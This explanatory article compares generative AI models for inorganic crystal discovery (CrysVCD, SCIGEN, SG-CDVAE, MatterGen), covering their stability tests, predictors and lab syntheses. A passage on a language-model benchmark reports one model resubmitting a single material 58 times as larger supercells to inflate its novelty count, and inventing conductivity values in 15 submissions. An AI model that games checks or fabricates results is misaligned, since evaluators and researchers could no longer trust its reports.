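GeC is also a poor example of a thermodynamically stable material. Jankousky and colleagues calculate that forming its lowest-energy structure, which is cubic, from germanium and graphite takes 0.82 eV per formula unit, or 0.41 eV per atom. GeC therefore lies at least 0.41 eV per atom above the hull, whereas CrysVCD's own threshold is 0.1 eV. The hexagonal form lies slightly higher than the cubic one.

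This probably explains why GeC is missing from MP-20, which has a similar stability limit. Generating GeC is therefore weak evidence of originality, though generating other materials outside MP-20 can be a sign of it.

CrysVCD's charge check would not have flagged the problem if its table includes the valences Ge⁴⁺ and C⁴⁻, which the Materials Project (2020) entry gives for cubic GeC. With those valences, GeC balances as an ionic compound. It would also skip the check as an alloy if both elements are on CrysVCD's list of elements that can have a valence of zero. Carbon is on the list. The supplement describes the list as "nonmetallic elements like H, B, C and common metallic elements", which leaves germanium's place unclear because it is a semiconductor on the border between metals and nonmetals.

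Fine-tuning for stability might have made the model less likely to generate GeC. CrysVCD can combine several labels, but the preprint describes the heat search as a separate fine-tuning and doesn't mention a stability label. Cheng told MIT News that "we're also prioritizing performance" in addition to stability. The preprint's text doesn't give the number of crystals from the heat search that achieved both.

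### Could anyone make it?

GeC may still be possible to make despite its high energy above hull. Jankousky and colleagues found that its hexagonal and cubic forms are both phonon-stable. They expect the change from one form to the other to be slow, because bonds must break before new ones can form. Hexagonal GeC, once made, would probably not turn into the cubic form at room temperature.

The team also estimated which structures GeC would be likely to adopt. A program built 2,000 cells of 12 atoms with random positions and relaxed each one with DFT. It then assigned each resulting structure a probability

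P ∝ g · exp(−E / kT),

where g is the number of random starts that ended in that structure, E is its energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A structure scores well if its energy is low or if many different starting points lead to it. At 300 kelvin the cubic form had a probability of 53% and the hexagonal form 38%. For tin carbide, a less stable relative, the likeliest result was separate layers of tin and carbon.

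These percentages compare structures within a small cell, where the boundary between two separated elements adds energy. In a larger sample that boundary matters much less, so decomposition becomes more favourable. Jankousky and colleagues expect GeC to decompose for that reason, but they note that chemists have reported rhenium carbide, whose energy is even further above that of its elements, at 0.64 eV per atom.

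Experimenters have made GeC mainly as thin films of the cubic form or mixed with silicon carbide. Films often take on the structure of the surface they grow on, which can favour a form that wouldn't appear by itself. Zinc oxide looks like a suitable surface for hexagonal GeC, since their atomic spacings differ by less than 0.5%.

Other films contain much less carbon. *Chemical Synthesis of Metastable Germanium-Carbon Alloys Grown Heteroepitaxially on (100) Si* describes high-quality layers, 30 to 120 nanometres thick, with up to 7% carbon. These layers are germanium crystals in which carbon atoms replace a few of the germanium atoms. GeC is 50% carbon, and its conductivity depends on the carbon and germanium atoms forming a regular pattern.

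Even a perfect film would conduct less heat than a large crystal, because phonons also collide with its surfaces. Muthaiah and Garg calculate that hexagonal GeC conducts only about 65 to 70 W/mK at a length of 100 nanometres. The form that is easiest to make would therefore miss the target of 100 W/mK.

### What a dielectric constant measures

An electric field pulls the positive and negative charges in an insulator slightly apart. The displaced charges partly cancel the field inside the material, and the dielectric constant, ε, is the factor by which they reduce it.

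A capacitor stores charge on two metal plates with an insulator, or dielectric, between them. The amount of charge it holds per volt is

capacitance = ε₀ · ε · area / thickness,

where ε₀ is a constant of nature. An insulator with a higher ε therefore lets a smaller capacitor store the same charge.

Transistors need the same property. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode, the gate, controls a current in the silicon below it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon, and a higher capacitance gives the gate better control. Engineers can raise the capacitance by making the layer thinner, but electrons leak through once it is only a nanometre or two thick. A material with a higher ε gives the same capacitance in a thicker layer. Silicon dioxide, the traditional choice, has an ε of 3.9, so a layer with an ε of 50 could be almost 13 times as thick.

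### A predictor trained on 944 crystals

DFT is too slow to compute the dielectric constant of every generated crystal, so Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it from the structure. They adapted the network from GNNOpt, an earlier model for optical properties, and trained it on the 944 crystals in MP-20 for which the Materials Project provides a DFT value. They then fine-tuned CrysVCD on the same crystals, set the target dielectric constant to 50 and used the predictor to pick out promising candidates.

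According to the predictor, many of the generated crystals exceeded 50, while few crystals in MP-20 do. The shift is encouraging, but its size is uncertain because the predictor had few examples in the range where the team relied on it most. The supplement calls the predictor's accuracy on test crystals reasonable but gives no error in the text.

Prediction errors matter more when a search keeps only the highest predictions. Suppose CrysVCD generates 1,000 crystals and only 10 truly exceed 50. If the predictor passes all 10 but also wrongly passes 2% of the others, the final list will contain about 20 false candidates and 10 real ones. The team acknowledges that the predictions may differ from experimental values.

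### CoSnO₂ along one axis

CoSnO₂ was among the highest-scoring candidates, and the Materials Project doesn't list it. The predictor gave it an ε of 62.2, and a DFT calculation gave 70.5 along one axis.

The two numbers probably measure different things, though they look close. Charges in a crystal may shift more easily in one direction than in another, so DFT returns a separate value for each of three axes. The predictor returns a single number for the whole crystal, presumably an average. The preprint's text gives the DFT value for only one axis. For the DFT average to equal 62.2, the other two values would have to average about 58. If both were 20, the average would be only 37, well below the target.

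The text also gives no energy above hull and no phonon result for CoSnO₂. The phonon test is especially important for this kind of material. Part of the dielectric constant comes from ions shifting in the field, and each vibration's contribution to that part is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. Strontium titanate, for example, owes its very high dielectric constant to an unusually soft (low-frequency) vibration.

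A search for high dielectric constants therefore favours crystals with soft vibrations, close to the point where ω becomes imaginary. Past that point, the computed dielectric constant no longer describes a real material. The search for heat conductors instead favours stiff bonds and high frequencies, so a crystal that combines a very high dielectric constant with excellent heat conduction would be hard to find.

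The energy test could also be hard to pass. The charges in CoSnO₂ balance if cobalt and tin are both at +2, since 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. But tin is often more stable at +4, and the same atoms could form tin dioxide, SnO₂, plus cobalt metal. That mixture is lower in energy than the two simple oxides, CoO and SnO. To lie on the hull, CoSnO₂ would have to be lower in energy than the mixture of SnO₂ and cobalt.

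A dielectric also needs a wide band gap, or electrons will leak through it. Hafnium oxide, now a standard gate insulator, combines an ε of about 20 to 25 with a gap of nearly 6 eV. Titanium dioxide can reach an ε of about 80 or more, but its gap of roughly 3 eV makes it a leaky insulator on silicon. The preprint's text gives no band gap for CoSnO₂. A narrow gap would also cast doubt on the high ε. Electrons shift more easily when the gap is small, and common versions of DFT underestimate band gaps, particularly in cobalt oxides, so they tend to overestimate the electrons' share of the dielectric constant.

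### Language models and the missing recipes

Some parts of a chip need a high dielectric constant (ε), but designers want a low one in the insulator between neighbouring wires. The wires and insulator act as an unwanted capacitor that charges and discharges with every signal, and a high ε makes this waste more energy. Designers also want the insulator to conduct heat, especially if they stack memory and logic, because heat has fewer ways out of a stack.

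Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can find such insulators. In each run, a model uses 30 to 100 million tokens (the units in which it reads and writes text) and submits candidates. A successful candidate must have a thermal conductivity above 20 W/mK, a dielectric constant below 10, sufficient stiffness and no phonon instability. The seven models in the test found more than 500 previously unknown materials. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run that met the targets.

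CoSnO₂ would fail this test because its dielectric constant is far too high. GeC would nearly pass. Its conductivity and stiffness are far above the minimum and its phonons are stable, but Jankousky and colleagues calculate a dielectric constant of 10.97 for the hexagonal form, just over the limit. GeC's main weakness is its energy above hull, which the benchmark's listed criteria don't include. Some of the 500 new materials may have the same weakness.

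The models also had to propose a way to make each material as a thin film. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists in film deposition, who also reviewed its grading. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough to try:

| Model | Recipes with critical flaws | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0 |
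| Kimi K3 | 100% | 0 |

The most common flaw was a recipe with no reasonable route to the intended crystal structure. Newer models may do better. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, so the benchmark doesn't yet show that any of its discoveries can be made.

The benchmark also showed that a count of new materials can easily be wrong. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger supercells, which the novelty check counted as different crystals. In another run, it invented the conductivities in 15 consecutive submissions. The benchmark recomputes the thermal properties, so invented values don't determine the score.

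CrysVCD generates a formula and a structure but no synthesis recipe, and the preprint reports no synthesis of either GeC or CoSnO₂. To make GeC, experimenters could start from existing work on thin films. For CoSnO₂, they would first have to find conditions that keep tin at +2 without turning the cobalt into metal.

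## SCIGEN and SG-CDVAE, which constrain geometry and symmetry

CrysVCD fixes a crystal's formula and lets DiffCSP place the atoms. SCIGEN (Structural Constraint Integration in a GENerative model), from the same MIT group, also builds on DiffCSP but fixes the positions of some atoms. In *Structural constraint integration in a generative model*, Okabe, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used SCIGEN to generate ten million crystals containing geometric patterns that can produce unusual magnetism. The paper appeared online in Nature Materials in September 2025. SG-CDVAE, a generator from 2026, instead constrains the symmetry of the whole crystal.

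### Why the patterns matter

Many atoms act like tiny magnets, and physicists call the direction of each one its spin. In some materials, neighbouring spins have the lowest energy when they point in opposite directions. On a square grid, every pair of neighbours can do this, because up and down can alternate like the colours of a chessboard.

Three spins on a triangle can't all point opposite to one another, a conflict physicists call frustration. If one spin points up and another down, the third must match one of them. If each opposite pair contributes an energy of −J and each matching pair +J, three opposite pairs would give −3J. But a triangle can have at most two opposite pairs, so its lowest possible energy is −J, which six of the eight possible arrangements share.

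A kagome lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, with hexagons between them. The number of spin arrangements tied for the lowest energy grows enormously with the size of the lattice, so the spins may never settle into a fixed order, even close to absolute zero. This state is called a quantum spin liquid, and physicists hope to use it to build quantum computers that resist errors. According to MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* (2025), a decade of research has produced only a dozen candidate materials, none of them confirmed.

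A honeycomb lattice has only hexagons, so up and down spins can alternate around each ring. It can still host a spin liquid if the forces between spins depend on the direction of each bond.

The Lieb lattice is a square grid with an extra atom at the midpoint of every edge. It interests physicists mainly because of its flat bands, which kagome lattices also have. An electron's energy in a crystal normally depends on its momentum, but in a flat band the energy is nearly the same at every momentum, so the electrons barely move and the forces between them dominate. This may lead to magnetism or superconductivity.

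Flat bands come from waves cancelling out. On a kagome lattice, an electron's wave can alternate between positive and negative around the six atoms of a hexagon. Each atom just outside the hexagon touches one positive and one negative atom, so their contributions cancel and the electron can't leave.

Choosing a crystal's space group doesn't guarantee any of these patterns. For example, stacking hexagonal layers with a sideways shift changes the symmetry of the whole crystal, although each layer keeps its pattern.

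### Overwriting the pattern at every step

For each crystal, SCIGEN picks a pattern, one of ten magnetic elements to form it, a distance between neighbouring atoms and a total number of atoms. It draws the distances from those in MP-20.

An earlier version of the paper, *Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates* (2024), lists the geometry of each pattern. A kagome layer needs two cell edges that meet at 120°, each twice the distance between neighbouring atoms. Its three atoms sit at (0, 0, z), (½, 0, z) and (0, ½, z). If manganese atoms are 2.6 ångströms apart, the two edges are 5.2 ångströms long. DiffCSP generates the third edge and all the other atoms.

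The program then works as follows:

1. It starts from a random crystal.
2. DiffCSP removes a little noise from the whole crystal, including the pattern atoms.
3. The program takes the ideal pattern and adds as much noise as the crystal should still have at that step.
4. It overwrites DiffCSP's values for the pattern with these noisy ones.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, which takes 1,000 rounds.

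As a formula, the crystal after each round is

M = m · M(pattern) + (1 − m) · M(DiffCSP),

where the mask m is 1 for every value that belongs to the pattern and 0 for the rest. Suppose an atom should end up at 0.50 and DiffCSP moves it to 0.46. The program discards the 0.46 and writes 0.50 plus the noise for that step, perhaps 0.52. The noise shrinks from round to round, so the atom closes in on 0.50.

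The added noise matters because DiffCSP was trained on crystals that were noisy throughout, so a perfect pattern inside an otherwise random crystal would be unlike anything in its training data. The other atoms adjust to the pattern because it is part of DiffCSP's input in every round. In honeycomb crystals, for example, they often end up in the centres of the hexagons.

SCIGEN corrects each structure as it forms, so it doesn't need to discard any for lacking the required pattern, though MIT's release describes it as blocking structures that break the rules. Image generators use a similar technique to fill in missing parts of a picture.

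SCIGEN needs no retraining, so a user can add it to an existing diffusion model and switch to a new pattern by changing the mask. CrysVCD's fine-tuning, by contrast, requires labelled crystals and further training for each new goal.

A rigid pattern can force atoms into unsuitable positions, so the team loosens the mask partway through when generating oxides related to the cuprate superconductors, whose copper and oxygen atoms form Lieb-like layers. This lets the oxide's atoms move to chemically reasonable distances while roughly keeping the pattern. Li₃MnO₄ is one of the crystals they generated this way.

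### Does the constraint preserve stability?

Okabe and colleagues prove mathematically that SCIGEN samples from DiffCSP's distribution, restricted to crystals with the chosen pattern. In principle, this is equivalent to running DiffCSP normally and keeping only the crystals that have the pattern. If one in 10,000 did, collecting 1,000 of them would take ten million runs of DiffCSP, compared with 1,000 runs of SCIGEN.

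The proof doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the constraint also preserves the stability of the output. Crystals with a kagome layer may be less stable on average than DiffCSP's other crystals, and sampling them faithfully would reproduce the difference. Ryotaro Okabe, the paper's first author, told MIT that "the ratio of stable materials goes down" with this approach.

### From ten million crystals to 26,000

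| Stage | Crystals | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with SCIGEN | 10.06 million | |
| Passed prescreening | 1.01 million | 10% |
| Sent to DFT | 26,000 | a sample |
| Completed the calculation | 24,743 | 95% |
| Reached an energy minimum | about 13,000 to 14,000 | 53% |

The last count depends on whether the 53% refers to all 26,000 crystals or only to the completed calculations.

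Prescreening consists of four filters. SMACT checks charge neutrality, the same kind of rule that CrysVCD applies before building a structure. SCIGEN's users apply it to finished crystals, after all 1,000 rounds. A density filter then adds up the volumes of the atoms and rejects a crystal if the total exceeds 1.7 times the volume of its cell. (The total can exceed the cell's volume because the spheres that represent bonded atoms overlap.)

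The remaining two filters are neural networks. One predicts whether a crystal lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and it was right for 83% of its test crystals. The other detects distorted structures. The team trained it on MP-20 crystals, labelling those with small random shifts as stable and those with larger shifts as unstable. It was right 99% of the time, but telling these two groups apart is much easier than predicting phonon stability.

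False candidates could outnumber real ones, as in CrysVCD's dielectric search. If 10 of every 100 crystals that reach the energy filter are within 0.1 eV, and the network correctly classifies 83% of both the good and the bad crystals, it would pass about 8 good crystals and 15 bad ones.

The 10% pass rate is also higher because the team first ran trials to find which numbers of atoms per cell passed most often, then favoured those numbers in the main run. Some patterns remained difficult. The great rhombitrihexagonal lattice, made of squares, hexagons and twelve-sided polygons, needs 12 atoms per cell for the pattern alone, and stable examples were so hard to generate that the team shows none.

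### What the 53% measures

The paper's abstract describes the 53% as "structural stability", but the test is weaker than CrysVCD's energy and phonon tests. A crystal passes if a fairly coarse DFT relaxation reaches an energy minimum within 150 steps. The test doesn't compare the crystal's energy with those of competing compounds, so a crystal could pass and still lie far above the hull.

The test also can't establish phonon stability. The program keeps the crystal's symmetry fixed while it moves the atoms, so a symmetrical crystal can stay in an arrangement whose energy would fall if the symmetry were broken.

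The calculation also leaves out magnetism, although magnetism is the reason for choosing these patterns. Okabe and colleagues treat the whole step as a first screening before more rigorous tests.

A neural network with 92% accuracy predicted magnetism in 41% of the structures, although MIT's release gives the impression that simulations found it. The network's training data may miss some magnetism, since only 27% of the neodymium compounds in them are labeled magnetic, and neodymium is an ingredient of the strongest permanent magnets.

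### The two compounds differ from the predictions

Weiwei Xie and Robert Cava's laboratories tried to make two of SCIGEN's predicted compounds, TiPdBi and TiPdSb, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. (MIT's release writes the second as TiPbSb, with lead, but the experiments used palladium.) The results had different compositions:

| Predicted | Made | Palladium, predicted | Palladium, made |
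|---|---|---|---|
| TiPdBi | TiPd₀.₂₂Bi₀.₈₈ | 33% of atoms | 10% of atoms |
| TiPdSb | Ti₀.₅Pd₁.₅Sb | 33% of atoms | 50% of atoms |

Their crystal symmetries also differed from the predictions. Okabe and colleagues attribute this to disorder among the atoms and to competing structures that are more stable under laboratory conditions. Their model was trained on zero-temperature calculations and doesn't account for either. They write that the experiments do not serve as "direct validations", which is more cautious than MIT's statement that the predictions largely matched the real materials' properties.

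The measured magnetism is also ordinary. The bismuth compound is paramagnetic, meaning a magnetic field weakly attracts it, and the antimony compound is diamagnetic, meaning a field weakly repels it. Neither result is evidence of a spin liquid.

The compounds don't test the large search very directly either. Neither contains any of the ten magnetic elements the team used to form the patterns in that search, so they probably came from a separate run with titanium in the pattern. The experiments show that SCIGEN can suggest combinations of elements that form new compounds, but not that it can predict a compound's structure.

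### Building in symmetry

A space group is a set of operations, such as rotations and reflections, that leave a crystal unchanged. Many atomic positions can therefore be worked out from others. For example, a one-third turn about the centre of a kagome hexagon moves each of the layer's three kinds of site onto another, so a model that applies this symmetry has to place only one of the three atoms. An ordinary diffusion model places all three separately, and small errors can leave the crystal slightly asymmetrical.

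SG-CDVAE (Space Group Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoders) adds symmetry to an older generator, CDVAE. According to *WyckoffDiff* (2025), CDVAE first draws a random list of numbers and decodes it into a cell, a number of atoms and a rough composition. It then keeps the cell fixed while a diffusion process refines the positions and elements.

Osama (2026), in *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics*, describes the changes in SG-CDVAE, which its developers presented in npj Computational Materials. During training, one neural network encodes the atoms and the cell. Another encodes the space group as matrices, each of which represents a symmetry operation in the form

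x′ = Rx + t,

where R rotates or reflects a position x and t shifts it. A reflection that turns (x, y, z) into (x, y, −z), for instance, has t = 0 and an R that reverses only the third coordinate. The model combines both encodings into one list of numbers, from which it predicts the composition, the cell and the space group. To generate a crystal, it draws numbers for the geometry, predicts a compatible space group and then moves the atoms into place with gradually shrinking random steps.

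The developers used SG-CDVAE to look for antiferromagnets, materials in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions and cancel out. SCIGEN's triangular and kagome patterns, by contrast, are meant to frustrate this kind of order. Antiferromagnets could make good computer memory because outside magnetic fields hardly disturb them and their spins can change direction very fast.

These materials are hard to find by calculation. According to *A Generative Framework for Predicting Antiferromagnets*, a paper on another search, DFT has difficulty with their strong electron interactions and complicated magnetic order. The same atoms can have many spin arrangements, and a researcher has to find the one with the lowest energy.

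SG-CDVAE generated about 110,000 structures, which screening reduced to 80 highly symmetrical candidate antiferromagnets. Calculations confirmed that four of these are both thermodynamically and phonon-stable. Those four have stronger computational support than SCIGEN's roughly 13,000 relaxed crystals, which have passed neither a DFT comparison with the hull nor a phonon test.

### When to choose the symmetry

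Fixing the symmetry too early can also cause problems. DiffCSP++ takes its symmetry templates from known crystals, so it can't generate new structure types. CrystalGF chooses a space group before placing any atoms and often picks the wrong one. *DynaCrys* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the space group change during generation, together with the elements and the sites they occupy, and allows only compatible combinations at each step. The paper reports the best results so far among symmetry-aware generators on standard benchmarks.

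OMatG-FC, the model in *Framework-Constrained Materials Generation* (Martirossyan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), takes nearly the reverse approach to CrysVCD. It copies the cell's shape and all the atomic positions from a known crystal, then generates only the elements and the cell's volume.

OMatG-FC achieved a leading rate of stable, new and distinct crystals on LeMat-GenBench, so a strict geometric constraint doesn't have to reduce stability. But OMatG-FC takes its geometries from known materials, most of which are stable, while SCIGEN's patterns are often rare or unknown in real crystals. Martirossyan and colleagues count only 2,050 known structure types in a major catalogue. They consider it an open question whether generators produce so few new types because the models are weak or because most workable types already occur in nature.

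### Why the yields can't be ranked

The percentages for CrysVCD, SCIGEN and SG-CDVAE describe different tests on different groups of crystals:

| Result | Crystals counted | What they had to pass |
|---|---|---|
| CrysVCD, 85% | Output of a fine-tuned model | Energy within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, by MatterSim |
| CrysVCD, 68% | Output of a fine-tuned model | Phonon test, by MatterSim |
| SCIGEN, 10% | All output, with a required pattern | Charge, density and two neural networks |
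| SCIGEN, 53% | A sample of those that passed prescreening | DFT relaxation within 150 steps |
| SG-CDVAE, 0.07% | All output | Screening for symmetrical antiferromagnets |
| SG-CDVAE, 5% | The 80 candidates | Both stability tests |

SCIGEN's 53% isn't directly comparable with CrysVCD's 68%, because prescreening had already removed 90% of SCIGEN's crystals. If the DFT sample was representative, only about 5% of everything SCIGEN generated would pass both prescreening and relaxation. Comparing that 5% with the 68% would also be unfair, because CrysVCD's crystals, unlike SCIGEN's, didn't have to contain a rare pattern. SG-CDVAE had four successes out of 110,000 partly because few crystals are symmetrical antiferromagnets.

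A fair comparison would run the same energy and phonon tests on random samples of unfiltered output from each generator. Testing DiffCSP with and without SCIGEN this way would also measure how much the geometric constraint reduces stability.

### One really good material

Mingda Li, who led both SCIGEN and CrysVCD, doesn't think the number of stable materials is the right goal. "We just need one really good material," Li told MIT, saying that large companies' models aim for stability but materials science doesn't usually advance that way.

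This argument is reasonable when a useful material needs a rare feature. Suppose 68% of a generator's crystals are stable but only one in 1,000 has a kagome layer of magnetic atoms. If the two properties are unrelated, about seven in 10,000 crystals will have both. A generator that puts the layer in every crystal would produce 100 such crystals in 10,000, even if only 1% were stable.

The argument is weaker if the feature doesn't reliably lead to the property. Cava told MIT that the right lattice is "necessary but not sufficient" for many quantum spin liquids. A stable kagome crystal may still have ordinary magnetism, and someone has to make the crystal and measure it to find out. SCIGEN's million prescreened candidates are more than any laboratory could try, so finding a really good material still depends on better ways to choose among them.

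Stability is one criterion for choosing. Li's group had posted the CrysVCD preprint two months before the SCIGEN release, and the two methods could probably work together, since both use DiffCSP. CrysVCD could supply a balanced formula with three manganese atoms, and SCIGEN could hold those atoms in a kagome layer while DiffCSP places the rest. CrysVCD's valence table would first need to include lanthanides, which make up five of SCIGEN's ten magnetic elements.

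## MatterGen, which learns chemistry from data

CrysVCD, SCIGEN and SG-CDVAE each build a rule into the generator, for charge, geometry and symmetry respectively. MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft Research, has no charge rule. It generates the elements, positions and cell together, and it learned which combinations are plausible from 607,683 computed crystals, over 13 times as many as MP-20 contains. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) tested its output with DFT and made one of its crystals in the laboratory. Their results are the strongest case for leaving chemical rules out.

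### Noise for elements, positions and cell

During training, a program damages each part of a crystal in a different way. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* describes these methods in detail.

Elements need special treatment because an atom can't change gradually from one element to another. At each step, every atom has a small chance of losing its element label and becoming "masked". Masked atoms stay masked, and by the last step every atom is masked. The network learns to restore the labels.

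The program adds random shifts to the atoms' positions, using the same wrap-around rule as DiffCSP, until an atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. It also divides the shifts by the cube root of the number of atoms. Positions are fractions of the cell's edges, so a shift of 0.1 covers more distance in a bigger cell. A cell with eight atoms has roughly twice the edge length of a cell with one, so halving the shift keeps the distance about the same.

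The noisy cell at step t is

L_t = √ᾱ_t · L₀ + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · μI + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · σε.

The first and last terms work as in DiffCSP, except that σ scales the noise to the number of atoms. The middle term is new and pulls the cell towards a cube with edges of length μ, which gives each atom the average amount of space in the training data. At 20 cubic ångströms per atom, for example, an eight-atom cell would drift towards a cube with edges of 5.4 ångströms. Without this term, most of the noisy cells were tiny and steeply slanted, with atoms crushed together. The team explains in Nature's *Peer Review File* that the pull doesn't favour cubic crystals in the output, because the denoising steps gradually subtract it.

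The program adds the three kinds of noise independently, but the network uses all three parts of the crystal to remove each kind. The elements and positions can therefore affect each other. In CrysVCD, influence runs only from the formula to the structure.

### Steering with adapter modules

To steer MatterGen towards a property, the team fine-tunes it with adapters, small networks placed before each of its four main layers. An adapter changes the network's description of an atom, H, to

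H′ = H + f(g),

where g is a list of numbers encoding the requested property and f is the adapter. The last layer of f starts with all its weights at zero, so at first H′ equals H and the model works exactly as it did before. Fine-tuning then adjusts the adapters and the rest of the network together. CrysVCD's structure generator adds its label only once, to the initial description of each atom. Both systems use a guidance weight of 2.

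In one test, the team used MatterGen to generate crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed from all sides) of 400 gigapascals (GPa). With up to 180 DFT property calculations, they found 106 new, stable crystals above that value. Screening existing databases with the same limit yielded 40, and the labelled training data contained only two. However, MatterGen must be fine-tuned separately for each combination of properties.

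### Stable, unique and new

Zeni and colleagues judge a generator by the share of its crystals that meet three conditions:

- A crystal is stable if, after relaxation with DFT, it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of a hull built from 850,384 crystals.
- It is unique if it matches no other crystal from the same generator.
- It is new if it matches none of those 850,384 crystals, nor any of 117,652 disordered crystals from a database of experimental structures.

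Of 1,024 crystals from MatterGen, 75% were stable, 59% were new and all were unique. Only 38.6% met all three conditions. These figures imply that about 65% of the new crystals were stable, compared with about 90% of the known ones, so repeating known crystals raises a generator's stability rate.

Of MatterGen's crystals, 78% were stable when measured against the Materials Project's smaller hull, which CrysVCD also uses. Cheng and colleagues report 85% for CrysVCD, but that was after fine-tuning for stability and used energies from MatterSim. MatterGen's figure comes from DFT calculations, and the model had no charge rule or stability labels.

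The choice of threshold affects the results even more than the choice of hull. Only 3% of MatterGen's crystals were on or below the larger hull, and 1.7% were also unique and new. A referee objected to the looser threshold for this reason. The team replied in its supplement that a threshold of zero would exclude many materials that chemists can make.

Uniqueness also depends on batch size, falling from 100% among 1,000 crystals to 52% among 10 million. But the larger batch contained more than 2,000 experimentally known structures that the team had kept out of the training data, which is good evidence that MatterGen had learned some chemistry.

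### How much comes from the data

The team also trained DiffCSP, the model that places CrysVCD's atoms, on the large dataset:

| Generator | Training data | Stable, unique and new |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCSP | MP-20 | about 14% |
| MatterGen | MP-20 | 22.6% |
| DiffCSP | Large dataset | 33.3% |
| MatterGen | Large dataset | 38.6% |

(The first figure follows from the team's statement that MatterGen produced 60% more such crystals than earlier models when trained on MP-20.)

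Training on a larger dataset more than doubled DiffCSP's score, while switching to MatterGen on that dataset added only five points. CrysVCD might therefore gain more from a larger training set than from a better charge rule, although Cheng and colleagues would first have to label the new formulas with valences.

MatterGen's design still matters when data are scarce. With the MP-20 dataset, its score fell from 22.6% to 4.3% when the team replaced masking with a method that treats elements as continuous numbers. Generation failed completely when they used a standard noise process for the cell.

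### Standings on later benchmarks

LeMat-GenBench, the benchmark on which none of 12 generators exceeded 1% stable, unique and new crystals, looks much stricter than MatterGen's own test. Much of the difference comes from the threshold, because the benchmark counts a crystal as stable only if it is at or below the hull and reports those within 0.1 eV separately as metastable. The comparable figure from MatterGen's own test is 1.7%, measured against a hull with fewer competing materials.

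Betala and colleagues found that no generator did best on every measure. Among 2026 models, OMatG-FC reached a leading rate of stable, unique and new crystals on this benchmark, and DynaCrys did best among generators that build in symmetry. But small differences on the leaderboard may mean little. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026), a paper on OMatG-FC, explains that the benchmark uses three machine-learned potentials instead of DFT, and that some developers relax their crystals before submitting them. The benchmark also uses a tighter tolerance than the default for matching structures, so two similar crystals are more likely to count as different.

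Ion exchange, an older method, beat MatterGen on stability in Szymanski and Bartel's comparison, but the generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

### Can data replace the charge rule?

The main argument for MatterGen's approach is that a model trained on examples can reproduce any unusual valences they contain, including those of real materials that a fixed table of valences would exclude. With enough data, the model should also learn to avoid most impossible formulas without an explicit rule.

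Cheng and colleagues accept that a model can learn chemical rules from a large enough dataset, and that their own method may miss valuable materials with exotic valences. But they argue that the best current models still propose implausible formulas, though they give no rate in the preprint's text.

MatterGen's most stable crystals offer some evidence for both sides. Of the 1,024 crystals in the batch, 17 were unique, new and on or below the hull, and the charges in seven of those don't balance with common valences. Five of the seven, such as Ba₄Au and GdScBi, consist largely of metals, where counting charges means little, so rejecting them for their charge would be a mistake.

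The other two are KCl₈ and AlI₇. Potassium can give up only one electron, so KCl₈ has seven chlorine atoms too many, much like the NaCl₂ example at the start. The surplus chlorine probably sits in the crystal as molecules and would escape as gas at room temperature. A charge check would catch this, but the energy test misses it because it applies at absolute zero, where chlorine is a solid.

AlI₇ is a less clear case, because iodine atoms can bond to one another and share a charge. Caesium triiodide (CsI₃), for example, is a real compound that fails the same check.

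Such cases are too rare for a charge rule to improve the overall results much. OxiGen, which adds charge balance to a model built on MatterGen, raised the share of stable, unique and new crystals by only about one percentage point. The rule is more useful for removing absurd formulas like KCl₈ before anyone spends time on them.

More data may not remove them all either. Much of MatterGen's dataset consists of hypothetical crystals that other programs proposed, and Metni and colleagues warn that crystal databases over-represent certain elements, symmetries and structure types. Learned rules can also be approximate. MatterGen, for example, generates too many crystals with no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell, and when the team requested a particular space group, only 53% of the crystals had it on average.

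Combining the two approaches would take some work. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for automated materials searches, notes that users can restrict MatterGen to a set of elements but can't directly give it an exact formula, which is what CrysVCD's first stage produces.

### TaCr₂O₆: from target to sample

For their laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues generated crystals with target bulk moduli of 50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa, then narrowed them down:

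| Step | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Contain oxygen | 7,919 |
| Within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull (MatterSim) | 2,196 |
| New and unique | 551 |
| Phonon-stable (MatterSim) | 119 |
| Within 0.03 eV per atom of the hull (DFT) | 75 |
| Chosen by experts | 4 |
| Reported as made | 1 |

The phonon test removed 78% of the crystals that reached it, even though all of them had already passed an energy test.

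The one success was a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, with a target bulk modulus of 200 GPa and a DFT value of 222 GPa. The team pressed a diamond tip into the sample at four places and converted the results into bulk moduli, using a DFT value for one of the constants. The average was 158 GPa, but they took the highest value, 169 GPa, as their best estimate because gaps in the pressed powder would make the material seem softer. The paper's claim that the result was within 20% of the target depends on that choice, since the average is 21% below the target.

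During peer review, a referee pointed out that if chromium in TaCr₂O₆ has its usual valence of +3, tantalum would need +6 to balance the six oxygens, and tantalum has no stable +6 state. The team's X-ray measurements indicated Ta⁵⁺ with a mixture of Cr³⁺ and Cr⁴⁺, which balances the charges (5 + 3 + 4 − 12 = 0). The referee accepted that this explained the formula but noted that Cr⁴⁺ is uncommon. CrysVCD could generate this combination only if its table includes Cr⁴⁺.

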